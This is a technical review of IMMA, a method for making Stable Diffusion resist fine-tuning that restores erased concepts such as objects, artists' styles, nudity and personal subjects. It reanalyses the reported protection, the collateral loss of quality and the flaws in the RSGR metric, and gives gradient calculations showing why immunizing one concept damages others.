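That sentence describes the average, but few of the ten classes are near it. For the French horn, IMMA gained 79.8 points of protection and lost 7.3 points of accuracy, while for the cassette player it gained 1.8 and lost 25.6. The loss exceeds the gain for the cassette player, garbage truck, chain saw and English springer. The gain and loss differ by less than three points for the springer and for the golf ball, where the gain is larger. Both differences could be due to chance, which can move an accuracy by up to about four points with 500 pictures per class.

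Across the ten classes, larger gains in protection went with, if anything, smaller losses of quality elsewhere; the correlation is about −0.5. Ten classes are too few to read much into the negative sign, but they don't support the idea that a developer loses half a point of quality elsewhere for each point of protection gained.

The gain varies so much because it depends mostly on the accuracy LoRA reaches without IMMA. After LoRA with IMMA, accuracy on the erased class is below 1% in eight cases, 7.6% for the garbage truck and 11.8% for the church. Without IMMA, it ranges from 2% to 91%. A low gain therefore usually means that LoRA relearned little of the concept even without IMMA, not that IMMA failed to prevent relearning.

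LoRA had very little to restore for the cassette player. Gandikota and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same ten classes before any erasure, and the classifier recognized only 15.6% of its cassette players. ImageNet has separate classes for cassettes and tape players, so the classifier may have assigned many of the rest to those. Even if LoRA had fully restored the cassette player and IMMA had fully prevented this, the gain would have been about 15 points, still well below the accuracy lost.

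The other gains are low for a different reason. After three epochs of LoRA, the erased models had recovered only about a fifth of the original model's scores on the English springer (92.5%), golf ball (97.4%) and chain saw (66.0%), whereas the church was back to 73.4%, close to its original 73.8%. Three epochs of 20 pictures is a short training run, only 60 steps if each step uses one picture, and a user who wanted to restore one of these concepts would train for longer.

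Other evidence suggests that three epochs understate what the golf ball model could relearn. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased the golf ball from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. They then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other concepts, starting with those closest in meaning to the golf ball. They counted the golf ball as back when at least 30% of the generated pictures passed a classifier and the CLIP score was within 0.02 of the original model's. It was back after 50 pictures, and its accuracy peaked at 75%. In Zheng and Yeh's test, LoRA trained on actual golf balls and had reached 22.4% when they measured it.

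The protection gained depends on how long the user trains the model, while the accuracy loss is already present when the developer releases it. Suppose a user trained until accuracy on the springer returned to 92.5% without IMMA but stayed at 0.8% with it. The gain would then be about 92 points instead of 15, with the same loss of 17.6 points. Longer training might also weaken the immunization, which would shrink the gain again. The loss exceeds the gain in four of ten cases after three epochs, but that count would probably be different after twenty.

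The two averages are also not directly comparable, because the gain is for one class and the loss is averaged over nine. Suppose users generate 100 pictures of each of the ten classes, fine-tuning the model first for the erased one. IMMA would prevent about 43 recognizable pictures of the erased class and lose about 192 of the others. A developer could reasonably accept that if the 43 were sexual images of a real person and the 192 were of fish and petrol pumps. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each picture does, how many users would try to restore the concept, and how many would simply use the model.

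### What the other nine classes do and do not measure

The 70.6% accuracy before immunization already includes the damage from ESD. Gandikota and colleagues found 78.2% for the original model, so erasure and immunization together lower accuracy by about 29 points, roughly 8 from erasure and 21 from immunization.

This division is approximate. Gandikota and colleagues used the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name, and Zheng and Yeh used a shorter one. The erased models also seem to differ. After the church class was erased, 54.2% of pictures from Gandikota and colleagues' model still showed a recognizable church, compared with 5.6% from Zheng and Yeh's. On average, Zheng and Yeh's erased models kept less of the erased class and more of the others. That would fit ESD-x, which acts mainly on the concept's name, but Zheng and Yeh say only that the models came from ESD's public code.

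Zheng and Yeh measured accuracy on the other classes by prompting the immunized model without further training, so the figure reflects generation quality, not benign adaptability. Measuring adaptability would require fine-tuning the immunized and erased models in the same way on one of the other nine classes and comparing the results. They made this kind of comparison only on personal subjects.

Classifier accuracy is also a crude measure of quality. A slightly distorted golf ball counts as a success if ResNet-50 still chooses the right label, while a decent picture counts as a failure if the classifier chooses a similar class. A model could get worse at detail, lighting and composition without any change in accuracy. For the protected concept, an accuracy of 0% means that the classifier did not recognize a parachute in any of the pictures, but a person still might.

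### Similarity scores for the objects

The Similarity Gap Ratio (SGR) does not depend on the classifier. It was positive for all ten objects on all three measures, so every fine-tuned model produced images less similar to the reference images with IMMA than without it. The table gives SGR as a percentage.

| Erased class | LPIPS | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 11.66 | 3.66 | 12.16 |
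| Garbage truck | 7.48 | 5.18 | 20.00 |
| Gas pump | 16.64 | 19.72 | 31.31 |
| Chain saw | 27.33 | 8.72 | 50.86 |
| English springer | 22.42 | 15.08 | 68.85 |
| Golf ball | 41.96 | 10.67 | 58.09 |
| Church | 10.09 | 12.51 | 14.33 |
| French horn | 6.88 | 8.11 | 30.25 |
| Parachute | 50.97 | 19.34 | 68.56 |
| Tench | 39.14 | 11.07 | 61.84 |
| Average | 23.5 | 11.4 | 41.6 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the individual values. In their text, Zheng and Yeh give 21.84% as the LPIPS average for the objects, which doesn't match those values. They give the same figure for the artists' styles, so it is probably a copying error. Their CLIP and DINO averages for the objects are correct.

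The classes where IMMA works best differ depending on whether the measure is SGR or classifier accuracy. The springer had one of the smallest gains in accuracy but the highest SGR by DINO, and the French horn had the second-largest gain but the lowest SGR by LPIPS. Over the ten classes, the correlation between gain in accuracy and SGR is close to zero with DINO and about 0.55 with CLIP, which is closer to a classifier in what it responds to.

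Timing could account for part of the disagreement. The accuracies come from three epochs of LoRA, while the similarity scores probably come from the full 20. If so, the springer, the golf ball and the chain saw may have returned later in the ordinary erased models but not in the immunized ones. Their high DINO ratios of 50% to 70% would then suggest that the three-epoch accuracies understate IMMA's protection on these classes. The low ratios for the church are harder to interpret. The immunized model may have begun to catch up by epoch 20, or pictures of buildings may resemble one another enough that even a failed attempt at a church scores well.

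### Artists' styles

On styles, Zheng and Yeh report SGR and a user study. Again all the ratios, in per cent, are positive:

| Artist | LPIPS | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.61 | 4.77 | 18.40 |
| Pablo Picasso | 28.08 | 4.56 | 21.81 |
| Tyler Edlin | 28.67 | 5.87 | 26.05 |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.34 | 9.34 | 14.99 |
| Kilian Eng | 26.78 | 4.59 | 25.73 |
| Claude Monet | 31.14 | 7.27 | 31.48 |
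| Thomas Kinkade | 18.47 | 9.44 | 39.59 |
| Kirbi Fagan | 16.18 | 1.18 | 15.07 |
| Average | 23.8 | 5.9 | 24.1 |

Here, all three averages in the paper's text (21.84%, 5.5% and 23.35%) are slightly lower than the averages of the individual values, but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

The average reduction for styles is little more than half as large as for objects when measured by DINO, and only about 6% when measured by CLIP. A low CLIP ratio is expected for a style. Two landscapes by different painters both show fields and sky, so a model can lose Van Gogh's brushwork entirely and keep most of the CLIP similarity. CLIP shows almost no effect for Kirbi Fagan, with a ratio barely above 1%, although LPIPS and DINO do show one. Zheng and Yeh plot LoRA fine-tuning for up to 50 epochs and describe the gap between models with and without IMMA as steady throughout for styles.

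The user study is easier to interpret than the ratios but narrower in scope. For each style, Zheng and Yeh showed 30 participants four reference pictures and two generated ones, one from a model with IMMA and one from a model without. They asked which generated picture was better in quality and more similar to the references. All 30 participants chose the one from the model without IMMA every time.

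Such unanimity means that the difference was plain to see, but not that the style was gone. A forced choice can't record whether the worse picture still looked like a Picasso, and because the question combined quality with likeness, a blurry but faithful imitation could lose on quality alone. Also, the reference pictures were Stable Diffusion's imitations rather than the artists' work. A comparison with real works, like the one in Gandikota and colleagues' study of ESD, would have shown whether the imitations still passed as the artists' work after IMMA and LoRA.

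*GIFT*, a paper by another group, also found that IMMA resists the relearning of a style. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 models on 20 generated Van Gogh pictures and then prompted them for a painting of a cat in his style. The model erased with ESD had relearned the style by step 100 and could apply it to cats, which were not in the training pictures. The model immunized with IMMA produced pure noise at every step shown, up to step 1,300. This attack was much longer than three epochs of 20 pictures.

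In this respect, deliberate relearning is harder to stop than accidental relearning. When Aladawi and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on other concepts, Van Gogh's style came back much later than the golf ball in models erased with ESD-u, and did not come back at all in models erased with ESD-x. They suggest that a style depends on many parts of the network, and that training on other concepts seldom reactivates all of them. An erased style may therefore be fairly safe from users with other aims, and IMMA is most useful against someone who trains on the artist's pictures.

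The experiment in *GIFT* also suggests that how strongly a developer applies IMMA makes a large difference. Zheng and Yeh's immunized models produced poorer or unrelated pictures when asked for the protected style. *GIFT*, which promotes its own method, reports that IMMA produced unbroken noise and badly damaged unrelated concepts. A stronger setting in *GIFT* would explain both the noise and the damage, although the two groups also used different versions of Stable Diffusion.

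### Nudity

For nudity, Zheng and Yeh generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the same 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues had used to test ESD. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, flagged 351 of them, with 454 detections in total. Zheng and Yeh used 50 of the flagged pictures for immunization and another 50 for the user's LoRA training, and kept the prompts for the remaining 251 for the test.

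After LoRA, the erased model without IMMA produced about 60% fewer detections than the original Stable Diffusion. With IMMA, it produced about 80% fewer, so immunization roughly halved the detections that remained. Gandikota and colleagues' erasure alone had cut the number of flagged pictures by 83%. They counted pictures rather than detections, but the similar figure suggests that IMMA kept the model close to its state before the fine-tuning.

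This result is less impressive given what the detector counts. The largest categories are male breasts with 173 detections, female breasts with 134, armpits with 89, bellies with 85 and feet with 65. Genitals and buttocks together account for only 49. Well over half of the detections are of body parts that appear in ordinary beach photographs, and a model could lower the total considerably by generating more clothed men. The eight categories add up to 595, not the stated 454, and Zheng and Yeh do not explain the difference. They also set NudeNet's confidence threshold at 0.05, low enough to let in many doubtful detections.

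The same combination of ESD and IMMA did badly in the *GIFT* experiments. The researchers immunized against pornographic pictures and then fine-tuned each model once on such pictures and once on a harmless concept, for up to 2,500 steps. IMMA alone blocked the explicit content, but the harmless concept came out poorly. ESD alone let the model learn both. Together, they failed to block the explicit content, and the model learned the harmless concept badly.

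That is unexpected given Zheng and Yeh's result, where adding IMMA to ESD halved nudity. The conflicting comparison is weak evidence because it rests on a few example pictures and comes from a group with a rival method to promote. However, it used a longer attack with real pornographic pictures, which is closer to what a determined user would do than fine-tuning on 50 images generated by Stable Diffusion. Zheng and Yeh did not measure how immunizing a model against nudity or a style affects other concepts, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures for the ten object classes whether the loss is larger or smaller in those cases.

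## IMMA on personal subjects: can the model still learn other things?

In their second set of experiments, Zheng and Yeh tried to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from learning one specific object, such as a particular car or purse. They erased nothing first because the model could not already draw these objects. They also fine-tuned the immunized models on other objects that the models should still be able to learn, so these experiments are their main evidence on benign adaptability.

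### Ten subjects and three fine-tuning methods

The ten subjects, each with four to six real photographs, come from CustomConcept101, a public collection for testing personalization. Zheng and Yeh immunized the model against each subject and tested three fine-tuning methods: Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and DreamBooth LoRA. The simulated user taught the model a new word for the subject, written [V], and then prompted it with "A [V] on the beach". Immunization used a different word, because a developer can't know which one a user will choose.

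The test is less realistic in its use of photographs. Zheng and Yeh do not mention setting any aside for the simulated user, and with only four in a set they had few to spare, so the user may have trained on the same photographs as IMMA. Someone who wanted to imitate a real person would probably have photographs that the developer had never seen. The experiments in *GIFT* used only subjects with more than eight photographs, so that defence and attack could have separate sets.

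The table gives SGR as a percentage, where a higher value means more protection.

| Subject | Textual Inversion, CLIP | Textual Inversion, DINO | DreamBooth, CLIP | DreamBooth, DINO | DreamBooth LoRA, CLIP | DreamBooth LoRA, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 9.35 | 53.49 | 2.03 | 12.56 | 8.60 | 43.21 |
| Car | 8.32 | 37.08 | 14.44 | 27.01 | 17.49 | 34.37 |
| Chair | 8.55 | 40.19 | −8.60 | −14.67 | 0.25 | 8.94 |
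| Glasses | 13.78 | 28.50 | 0.91 | 13.37 | 11.73 | 37.63 |
| Instrument | 8.61 | 48.85 | 2.18 | 24.64 | 13.66 | 40.38 |
| Wooden pot | 0.75 | 7.04 | 5.80 | 29.31 | 2.16 | 32.70 |
| Lighthouse | 7.82 | 36.33 | −1.19 | −7.41 | 7.67 | 48.36 |
| Motorbike | 12.16 | 48.36 | 2.37 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 6.40 |
| Houseplant | 15.35 | 41.23 | 1.21 | 9.21 | 0.05 | 24.88 |
| Purse | 5.80 | 24.43 | 3.59 | 24.97 | 3.58 | 0.52 |
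| Average | 9.05 | 36.55 | 2.27 | 11.97 | 6.62 | 27.74 |

On average, IMMA protected best against Textual Inversion and worst against DreamBooth. This order is expected, since Textual Inversion can change the least of the model and DreamBooth the most, but it does not hold for every subject. IMMA protected the wooden pot much better against DreamBooth than against Textual Inversion.

Measured by CLIP, IMMA gives hardly any protection against DreamBooth. The ratio is below 2.5% for seven of the ten subjects, and without the car the average would fall from 2.3% to 0.9%. DINO, which is better at telling particular subjects apart, gives more favourable results. *DreamBooth* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, suggests that CLIP is worse at this because captions leave out fine details. In one of its examples, CLIP scores a Textual Inversion picture higher than a DreamBooth picture that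 looks much more like the reference. DINO is also only a rough guide, as its correlation with people's preferences was 0.32.

Both measures can also depend on parts of a picture other than the subject. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) notes that a model that has memorized its training photographs can score highly by reproducing their background and style, even if it cannot draw the subject anywhere else. If fine-tuning taught the ordinary model to copy the room behind a chair, part of the SGR for that chair would measure how much worse the immunized model copies the room.

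Zheng and Yeh again asked 30 people to compare pictures, and all of them found the ones from models without IMMA closer to the references. Zheng and Yeh do not say which fine-tuning method produced the pictures. Unanimity would be surprising for DreamBooth on the motorbike, where both ratios are below 3%. They also show examples, without scores, in which DreamBooth LoRA could no longer reproduce the faces of particular people after IMMA. It is a pity that they did not measure this case, because reproducing faces is closer to the harm that immunization is meant to prevent than reproducing wooden pots is.

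### Where DreamBooth failed without any help

The chair and the lighthouse have negative ratios with DreamBooth, meaning the pictures were closer to the photographs with IMMA than without it. Zheng and Yeh found from the pictures that DreamBooth had failed to learn either subject even on the ordinary model. Both models therefore drew something else, and the ratio only shows which happened to come closer to the photographs.

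The chair and the lighthouse could be learned. IMMA lowered the DINO similarity for the lighthouse by 36% with Textual Inversion and by 48% with DreamBooth LoRA, so those methods had almost certainly learned something about it without IMMA. Zheng and Yeh used the same settings for all ten subjects with each method, and the DreamBooth settings probably didn't suit these two. A user whose first attempt failed would change the learning rate or train for longer, so the experiment leaves open how well IMMA protects the two subjects against DreamBooth.

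Without the subjects that have negative ratios, the DreamBooth averages rise to 4.1% by CLIP and 17.7% by DINO, still the lowest of the three methods. But leaving out only those subjects would favour IMMA. DreamBooth may have partly failed on other subjects too, and a small positive ratio there could also be due to chance. A fair comparison would set a minimum likeness that fine-tuning must reach on the ordinary model and apply it to all ten subjects.

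### Other fine-tuning methods and MIST

In these experiments, IMMA simulated the same fine-tuning method that the user later chose. *GIFT* counts this against IMMA, since a developer would have to immunize separately for each method. Zheng and Yeh did immunize a model against DreamBooth and fine-tune it with Textual Inversion, and they also tested the reverse. They report that IMMA remained effective in both cases, but they give only example pictures and no similarity scores.

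Protection is more plausible when the user's fine-tuning method is weaker than the one the developer simulated. A model that resists changes to its weights may well also resist Textual Inversion, which trains only a new word vector. Protection is less plausible when the developer simulated Textual Inversion and the user retrains the network with DreamBooth. IMMA gave only modest protection against DreamBooth even when it had simulated DreamBooth, so a few pictures are not enough to show that simulating Textual Inversion would protect against it. Zheng and Yeh did not include LoRA in this test.

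Zheng and Yeh also compared IMMA with MIST, the data-poisoning tool, at MIST's default settings. MIST was weak against JPEG compression and DreamBooth, and less consistent than IMMA against Textual Inversion. It lowered CLIP similarity for the purse and the glasses but not for the car, where IMMA lowered it by 8%. The raters also found MIST's effect less consistent. However, MIST doesn't change the model, so it cannot make the model worse at drawing or learning anything else, an advantage this comparison does not measure.

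### A measure of benign adaptability

To find out whether an immunized model can still learn other subjects, Zheng and Yeh introduced the Relative Similarity Gap Ratio, or RSGR. They fine-tuned the ordinary model and the immunized model in the same way on a subject and compared the pictures that the two produced. They did this for the protected subject and for the nine others, and computed

$$\mathrm{RSGR}=\frac{M(x_A^{o},x_I^{o})-M(x_A,x_I)}{M(x_A^{o},x_I^{o})} .$$

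$M$ is again CLIP or DINO similarity. $x_A$ and $x_I$ are pictures of the protected subject from the fine-tuned models without and with immunization, and $x_A^{o}$ and $x_I^{o}$ are the corresponding pictures of other subjects. Ideally, RSGR is large, which happens when immunization greatly changes the pictures of the protected subject, so that $M(x_A,x_I)$ is low, but hardly changes the others, so that $M(x_A^{o},x_I^{o})$ is high.

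The table gives RSGR as a percentage. Each row is for models immunized against the subject named.

| Protected subject | Textual Inversion, CLIP | Textual Inversion, DINO | DreamBooth, CLIP | DreamBooth, DINO | DreamBooth LoRA, CLIP | DreamBooth LoRA, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 15.24 | 70.69 | 19.66 | 36.99 | 17.55 | 49.66 |
| Car | 20.19 | 63.57 | 13.63 | 35.98 | 21.00 | 41.57 |
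| Chair | 8.49 | 22.50 | 6.62 | 17.72 | 4.49 | 18.90 |
| Glasses | 9.78 | 40.10 | 4.97 | 32.04 | 3.89 | 25.41 |
| Instrument | 19.14 | 57.66 | 4.44 | 24.59 | 12.24 | 29.92 |
| Wooden pot | 8.89 | 34.15 | 4.61 | 23.28 | 8.42 | 35.92 |
| Lighthouse | 20.57 | 51.85 | 16.53 | 35.06 | 24.28 | 53.12 |
| Motorbike | 18.59 | 67.18 | 6.08 | 2.60 | 8.67 | 28.63 |
| Houseplant | 16.32 | 55.22 | 5.12 | 25.05 | 11.77 | 41.02 |
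| Purse | 0.99 | 8.88 | 10.36 | 50.10 | 4.83 | 24.74 |
| Average | 13.82 | 47.18 | 9.20 | 28.34 | 11.71 | 34.89 |

All 60 values are positive. Zheng and Yeh conclude that IMMA works "without hurting the adaptability for personalizing for other concepts".

### What a positive RSGR can show

This conclusion does not follow, because RSGR depends only on the ratio of the two similarities. Suppose the similarity is 0.90 for other subjects and 0.60 for the protected one. RSGR is then (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90, or 33%. If the similarities are 0.60 and 0.40 instead, RSGR is still 33%, although the pictures of other subjects have changed as much as those of the protected subject did in the first case. A positive value means that immunization changed the other subjects less than the protected one, but both may have changed a lot.

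The reported averages do little to narrow down the similarity for other subjects. Suppose unrelated pictures have a CLIP similarity of 0.50, so the protected subject cannot score lower. The similarity for other subjects could then be anywhere from 0.58 to 1, given the average RSGR of 13.8% for Textual Inversion. Zheng and Yeh also plot the two similarities separately, which shows their levels, but they discuss only the gap between them.

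Knowing the levels would not be enough either, because RSGR compares the two models' pictures with each other and never with the photographs. If both models drew a user's dog faithfully, but one showed it running and the other showed it asleep, the similarity would drop although no harm was done. The similarity would also be high if both models failed in the same way. This could have happened in the DreamBooth experiments, where the ordinary model never learned the chair or the lighthouse. When these two served as other subjects, a close match would have meant only that both models drew the wrong thing.

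The same problem occurs with protected concepts, where RSGR can be high even when IMMA has protected nothing. With DreamBooth, the models immunized against the lighthouse have an above-average RSGR on both measures (16.5% and 35.1%), although their SGR is negative. With DreamBooth LoRA, the purse has an RSGR of 24.7% by DINO but an SGR of only 0.5%. Immunization changed the pictures of the purse but left them about as close to the real purse as before.

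It is also unclear what similarity to expect if immunization does no harm at all. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026), a later paper on personalization, gives the usual formula for comparing $n$ reference pictures $r_i$ with $m$ generated pictures $g_j$:

$$M=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\bigl(f(r_i),f(g_j)\bigr),$$

where $f$ gives the CLIP or DINO features of a picture and the cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. If one uses this formula on two sets of generated pictures, the result will be below 1 even when both sets come from the same model, because no two pictures are identical. To see how much of the difference is due to immunization, one would have to fine-tune the ordinary model twice and compare those two sets as well.

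The table's result for the purse with Textual Inversion even suggests that immunization changed the pictures of other subjects considerably. RSGR is 1.0% by CLIP and 8.9% by DINO, so those pictures changed almost as much as the pictures of the purse, which lost 24% of their DINO similarity to the photographs. The pictures of other subjects did not necessarily get worse, but a change of nearly the same size is hardly evidence that the model learned those subjects as well as before.

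A more direct test would compute SGR for the subjects the model is supposed to learn. If generated images of a user's dog resembled its photographs as closely with immunization as without, the ratio would be near zero. Zheng and Yeh had the photographs and the images generated under both conditions, but they do not report this comparison. The test should also check whether the model still follows the prompt, for example by showing the dog on a beach when the user asks for that. *Diffu-LoRA* recommends reading CLIP and DINO similarity together with a score for how well the image matches the prompt, since a model that just copies its training photographs can get a high similarity.

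Zheng and Yeh give one more direct example, from their test of raising the loss alone. After they immunized a model against the wooden pot this way, DreamBooth produced low-quality pictures of the purse. Even if the full method does better, it may still do harm. *GIFT* reports that IMMA impaired fine-tuning on harmless subjects, and the 21-point fall in accuracy on other ImageNet classes also makes it unlikely that IMMA left adaptability unharmed.

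## Why immunizing one concept damages others

IMMA lowered accuracy on the nine other ImageNet classes by 21 points on average, although classes such as dogs, churches and petrol pumps have little in common. The damage comes partly from how the model handles prompts and partly from what IMMA optimizes. Most of the relevant measurements come from concept erasure and apply only partly to immunization.

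### One set of weights for every prompt

A cross-attention layer uses the same weights for every concept. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) gives the usual equations, in which each layer has one key matrix and one value matrix for the words of any prompt.

A short calculation shows what follows when a developer takes a plain gradient step on the value matrix $W_V$. Let $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ be the vectors for the words of the protected prompt, and let $\delta_i$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the value of word $i$. The gradient for the matrix is the sum of the products $\delta_i\tau_i^{T}$. After an upward step of size $a$, a word with vector $\tau'$ in some other prompt therefore has a value that differs from its old one by

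$$a\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,(\tau_i\cdot\tau').$$

The more a word's vector overlaps with those of the protected prompt, the more its value changes. A word with no overlap would keep its old value. But Stable Diffusion's text encoder puts the same marker at the start of every prompt, and because it processes text from left to right, the marker's vector is the same whatever words follow. Any part of the step that goes through this vector therefore affects every prompt. The same is true of the key matrix. The query matrix works on image features, so changing it affects any picture with similar features.

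This sharing follows from the architecture, but the calculation doesn't give the size of the damage. Erasure experiments at least show that a change aimed at one word can alter the effect of other words. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased objects with six methods, then prompted the models for the erased object, described by an adjective, next to a second object. The original model applied the adjective to the second object in about 35% of pictures, compared with 52% to 61% for the edited models. In one example, the attention for "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

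Several studies have examined where networks represent concepts. According to earlier work summarized in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), cross-attention in networks like Stable Diffusion's brings in the meaning of the prompt, while self-attention deals more with spatial layout. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer. They scored every head for its importance to a given visual concept, which gave each concept a profile across all the heads. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) identified the layers that contribute most to particular content in newer transformer models, including FLUX. When those layers received a neutral prompt instead, the content disappeared from the picture.

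IMMA changes the cross-attention layers without regard to where the model represents the protected concept. Changing only the layers or heads that matter most for that concept might spare some others. These three papers did not test this for immunization, and the selected layers would still process every other prompt.

Leaving the cross-attention layers unchanged might not help much either. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) compared erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 71.3% after ESD-x and 70.4% after ESD-u, which does not change cross-attention. Concepts share weights throughout the network, and the sharing may be no worse in cross-attention than elsewhere.

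### How a step against one concept reaches another

The dot product of two gradients gives a first estimate of the damage. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the noise-prediction loss on the protected concept and $g_o$ the gradient of the loss on some other concept, both at the current weights $\theta$. The developer takes an ascent step of size $a$, so the new weights are $\theta+a\,g_p$. For a small step, each loss changes by approximately its own gradient times the movement:

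$$\Delta L_p\approx a\,(g_p\cdot g_p),\qquad \Delta L_o\approx a\,(g_o\cdot g_p).$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients $g_p=(1,0)$ for the protected loss and $g_o=(0.6,0.8)$ for the other loss, and a step size of $a=0.1$. The step raises the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. The protected loss rises by $0.1\times1=0.10$, and the other loss by $0.1\times0.6=0.06$. If the gradients were at right angles, the other loss would not change to first order, and if they pointed in opposing directions, it would fall.

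The developer could instead remove from the step the component that the two gradients share:

$$g_p-\frac{g_p\cdot g_o}{g_o\cdot g_o}\,g_o=(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.64,-0.48).$$

The dot product of this direction with $g_o$ is zero, so the other loss doesn't change to first order. But the protected loss rises by $0.1\times0.64=0.064$, which is 36% less than it would if we ignored the other concept.

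The more similar the two gradients are, the more of the original increase the correction removes. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the corrected step keeps a share $1-c^2$ of that increase, which is 99% when $c=0.1$ and about 10% when $c=0.95$. If visually similar concepts have similar gradients, an uncorrected step will damage them most, and sparing them will also remove the most from the increase. *GIFT* lists as a limitation of its method that damage is most likely where harmful and safe concepts share visual features, but it does not measure the effect.

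### Where the first-order estimate fails

Training lowers the average loss over all the training pictures, so in a fully trained model the gradient of that average is close to zero, and the gradients for individual concepts roughly cancel. If the protected concept, with gradient $g_p$, was in the training data, the gradients of all other concepts, suitably weighted, add up to about $-g_p$. The first-order estimate then predicts that a small step against the protected concept slightly *improves* the model on the average of all other concepts. The estimate can therefore explain why a close neighbour suffers, but not a broad loss of quality.

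Curvature can explain the broad loss. Including the next term gives

$$\Delta L_o\approx a\,(g_o\cdot g_p)+\tfrac12a^2\,g_p^{T}H_o\,g_p,$$

where $H_o$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the other loss. Suppose the model is at its best for some other concept, so $g_o=0$, and the loss on that concept has a curvature of 1 in the direction of the step. One step of 0.1 raises this loss by only 0.005. Ten steps in the same direction raise it by 0.5, and a hundred by 50. The damage grows with the square of the distance, so a concept with no overlap at the start can still suffer badly over a run of 1,000 steps.

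In Zheng and Yeh's object experiments, the weights did not start at a minimum of the loss, because ESD had already moved them and lowered accuracy on the other classes. The gradients therefore need not cancel, and even early steps could do harm on average.

The corrected step also becomes harder to find as the number of other concepts grows. In the two-weight example, if a third concept has the gradient $(0,1)$, no direction is at right angles to both $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$, so the developer cannot raise the protected loss while keeping the other two losses level. A real network has millions of weights, enough to leave many concepts unharmed, but the developer can only compute gradients for concepts they have pictures of, and would have to recompute those gradients as the weights change. Even then, an optimizer such as Adam, which IMMA uses, rescales each weight's step separately and can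 reintroduce some of the shared component.

### No term for other concepts and no upper limit

IMMA's objective has no term for other concepts, so nothing in the optimization counteracts damage to them, although the missing term doesn't cause that damage by itself.

Evidence from erasure is mixed on how much such a term would help. UCE, the method that edits cross-attention by a formula, has a term for keeping selected concepts. In tests by Lu and colleagues and by Saha and colleagues, it kept the most accuracy on other concepts of any method. But when Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased five of the ten ImageNet classes at once, UCE had the lowest accuracy on the remaining five. It scored 23.4%, compared with 78.0% for the original model and 41.2% for ESD. A fairer test of this cause would run one immunization method with and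 without the preservation loss that later methods add, which is the ordinary training loss on other concepts.

The lack of an upper limit on the loss is more clearly harmful. ESD trains the model to match a fixed target, so the gradient shrinks and the weights settle as the predictions approach it. Ascent on a squared error has no such end point, and the gradient grows with the error. With the one-weight loss $L=\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 0.1, each ascent step multiplies $\theta$ by 1.1. After 50 steps, $\theta$ is 117 times as large and the loss is nearly 14,000 times as large. Adam prevents the steps from growing like this, but the weights keep moving. The ascent term in *GIFT* has no cap either, so the problem is not unique to IMMA.

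Lu and colleagues increased the strength of each erasure method and used CLIP features to measure how far the generated pictures for the erased concept moved from the originals. The distance levelled off with ESD but kept growing roughly in proportion to the strength with plain gradient ascent.

They also measured how the methods affected unrelated concepts. Of these methods, their plain gradient ascent is the closest to IMMA's outer level. One of their tests was an attack with Textual Inversion, which immunization is also meant to withstand. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept.

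| Method | Erased concept, prompted by name | Erased concept, after Textual Inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |

Gradient ascent stopped Textual Inversion completely and did the most damage. Its 52.2% is close to the 49.3% that Zheng and Yeh measured on other classes after ESD and IMMA, but the setups differ too much for an exact comparison.

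But STEREO did almost as much damage without plain ascent. It searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them. The task-vector method trains the model towards the concept, then moves the weights the opposite way by an amount the developer chooses. Across all seven methods, the better a model resisted Textual Inversion, the lower its accuracy on unrelated concepts tended to be. An unlimited loss can therefore cause heavy damage, but capping it would not necessarily prevent that damage. The results also depend on how strongly Lu and colleagues applied each method, since a shorter ascent would have moved the weights less.

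### Raising the loss without simulated fine-tuning

In the one direct test on an immunized model, Zheng and Yeh raised the loss on the wooden pot without simulated fine-tuning, a method they call direct maximization. DreamBooth then produced poor pictures of a purse.

A purse and a wooden pot are different kinds of object, so the damage was not limited to similar concepts. It also affected benign adaptability, since the user had fine-tuned the model on the purse before generating images. However, the experiment does not show whether the model became unable to learn the purse or became so bad at drawing in general that learning the purse made no difference. Testing the immunized model on ordinary objects, without any fine-tuning, would have helped to distinguish these two failures.

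IMMA's inner level might limit the damage to other concepts, but only as a side effect, because the simulated fine-tuning cancels part of the ascent. In the simplified calculation for one round with DreamBooth, an inner step of size $b$ and an outer step of size $a$ together move the weights by about $(a-b)\,g_p$, while direct maximization moves them by $a\,g_p$. If $b$ is half of $a$, direct maximization moves the weights twice as far per round and, where curvature dominates, does about four times the damage.

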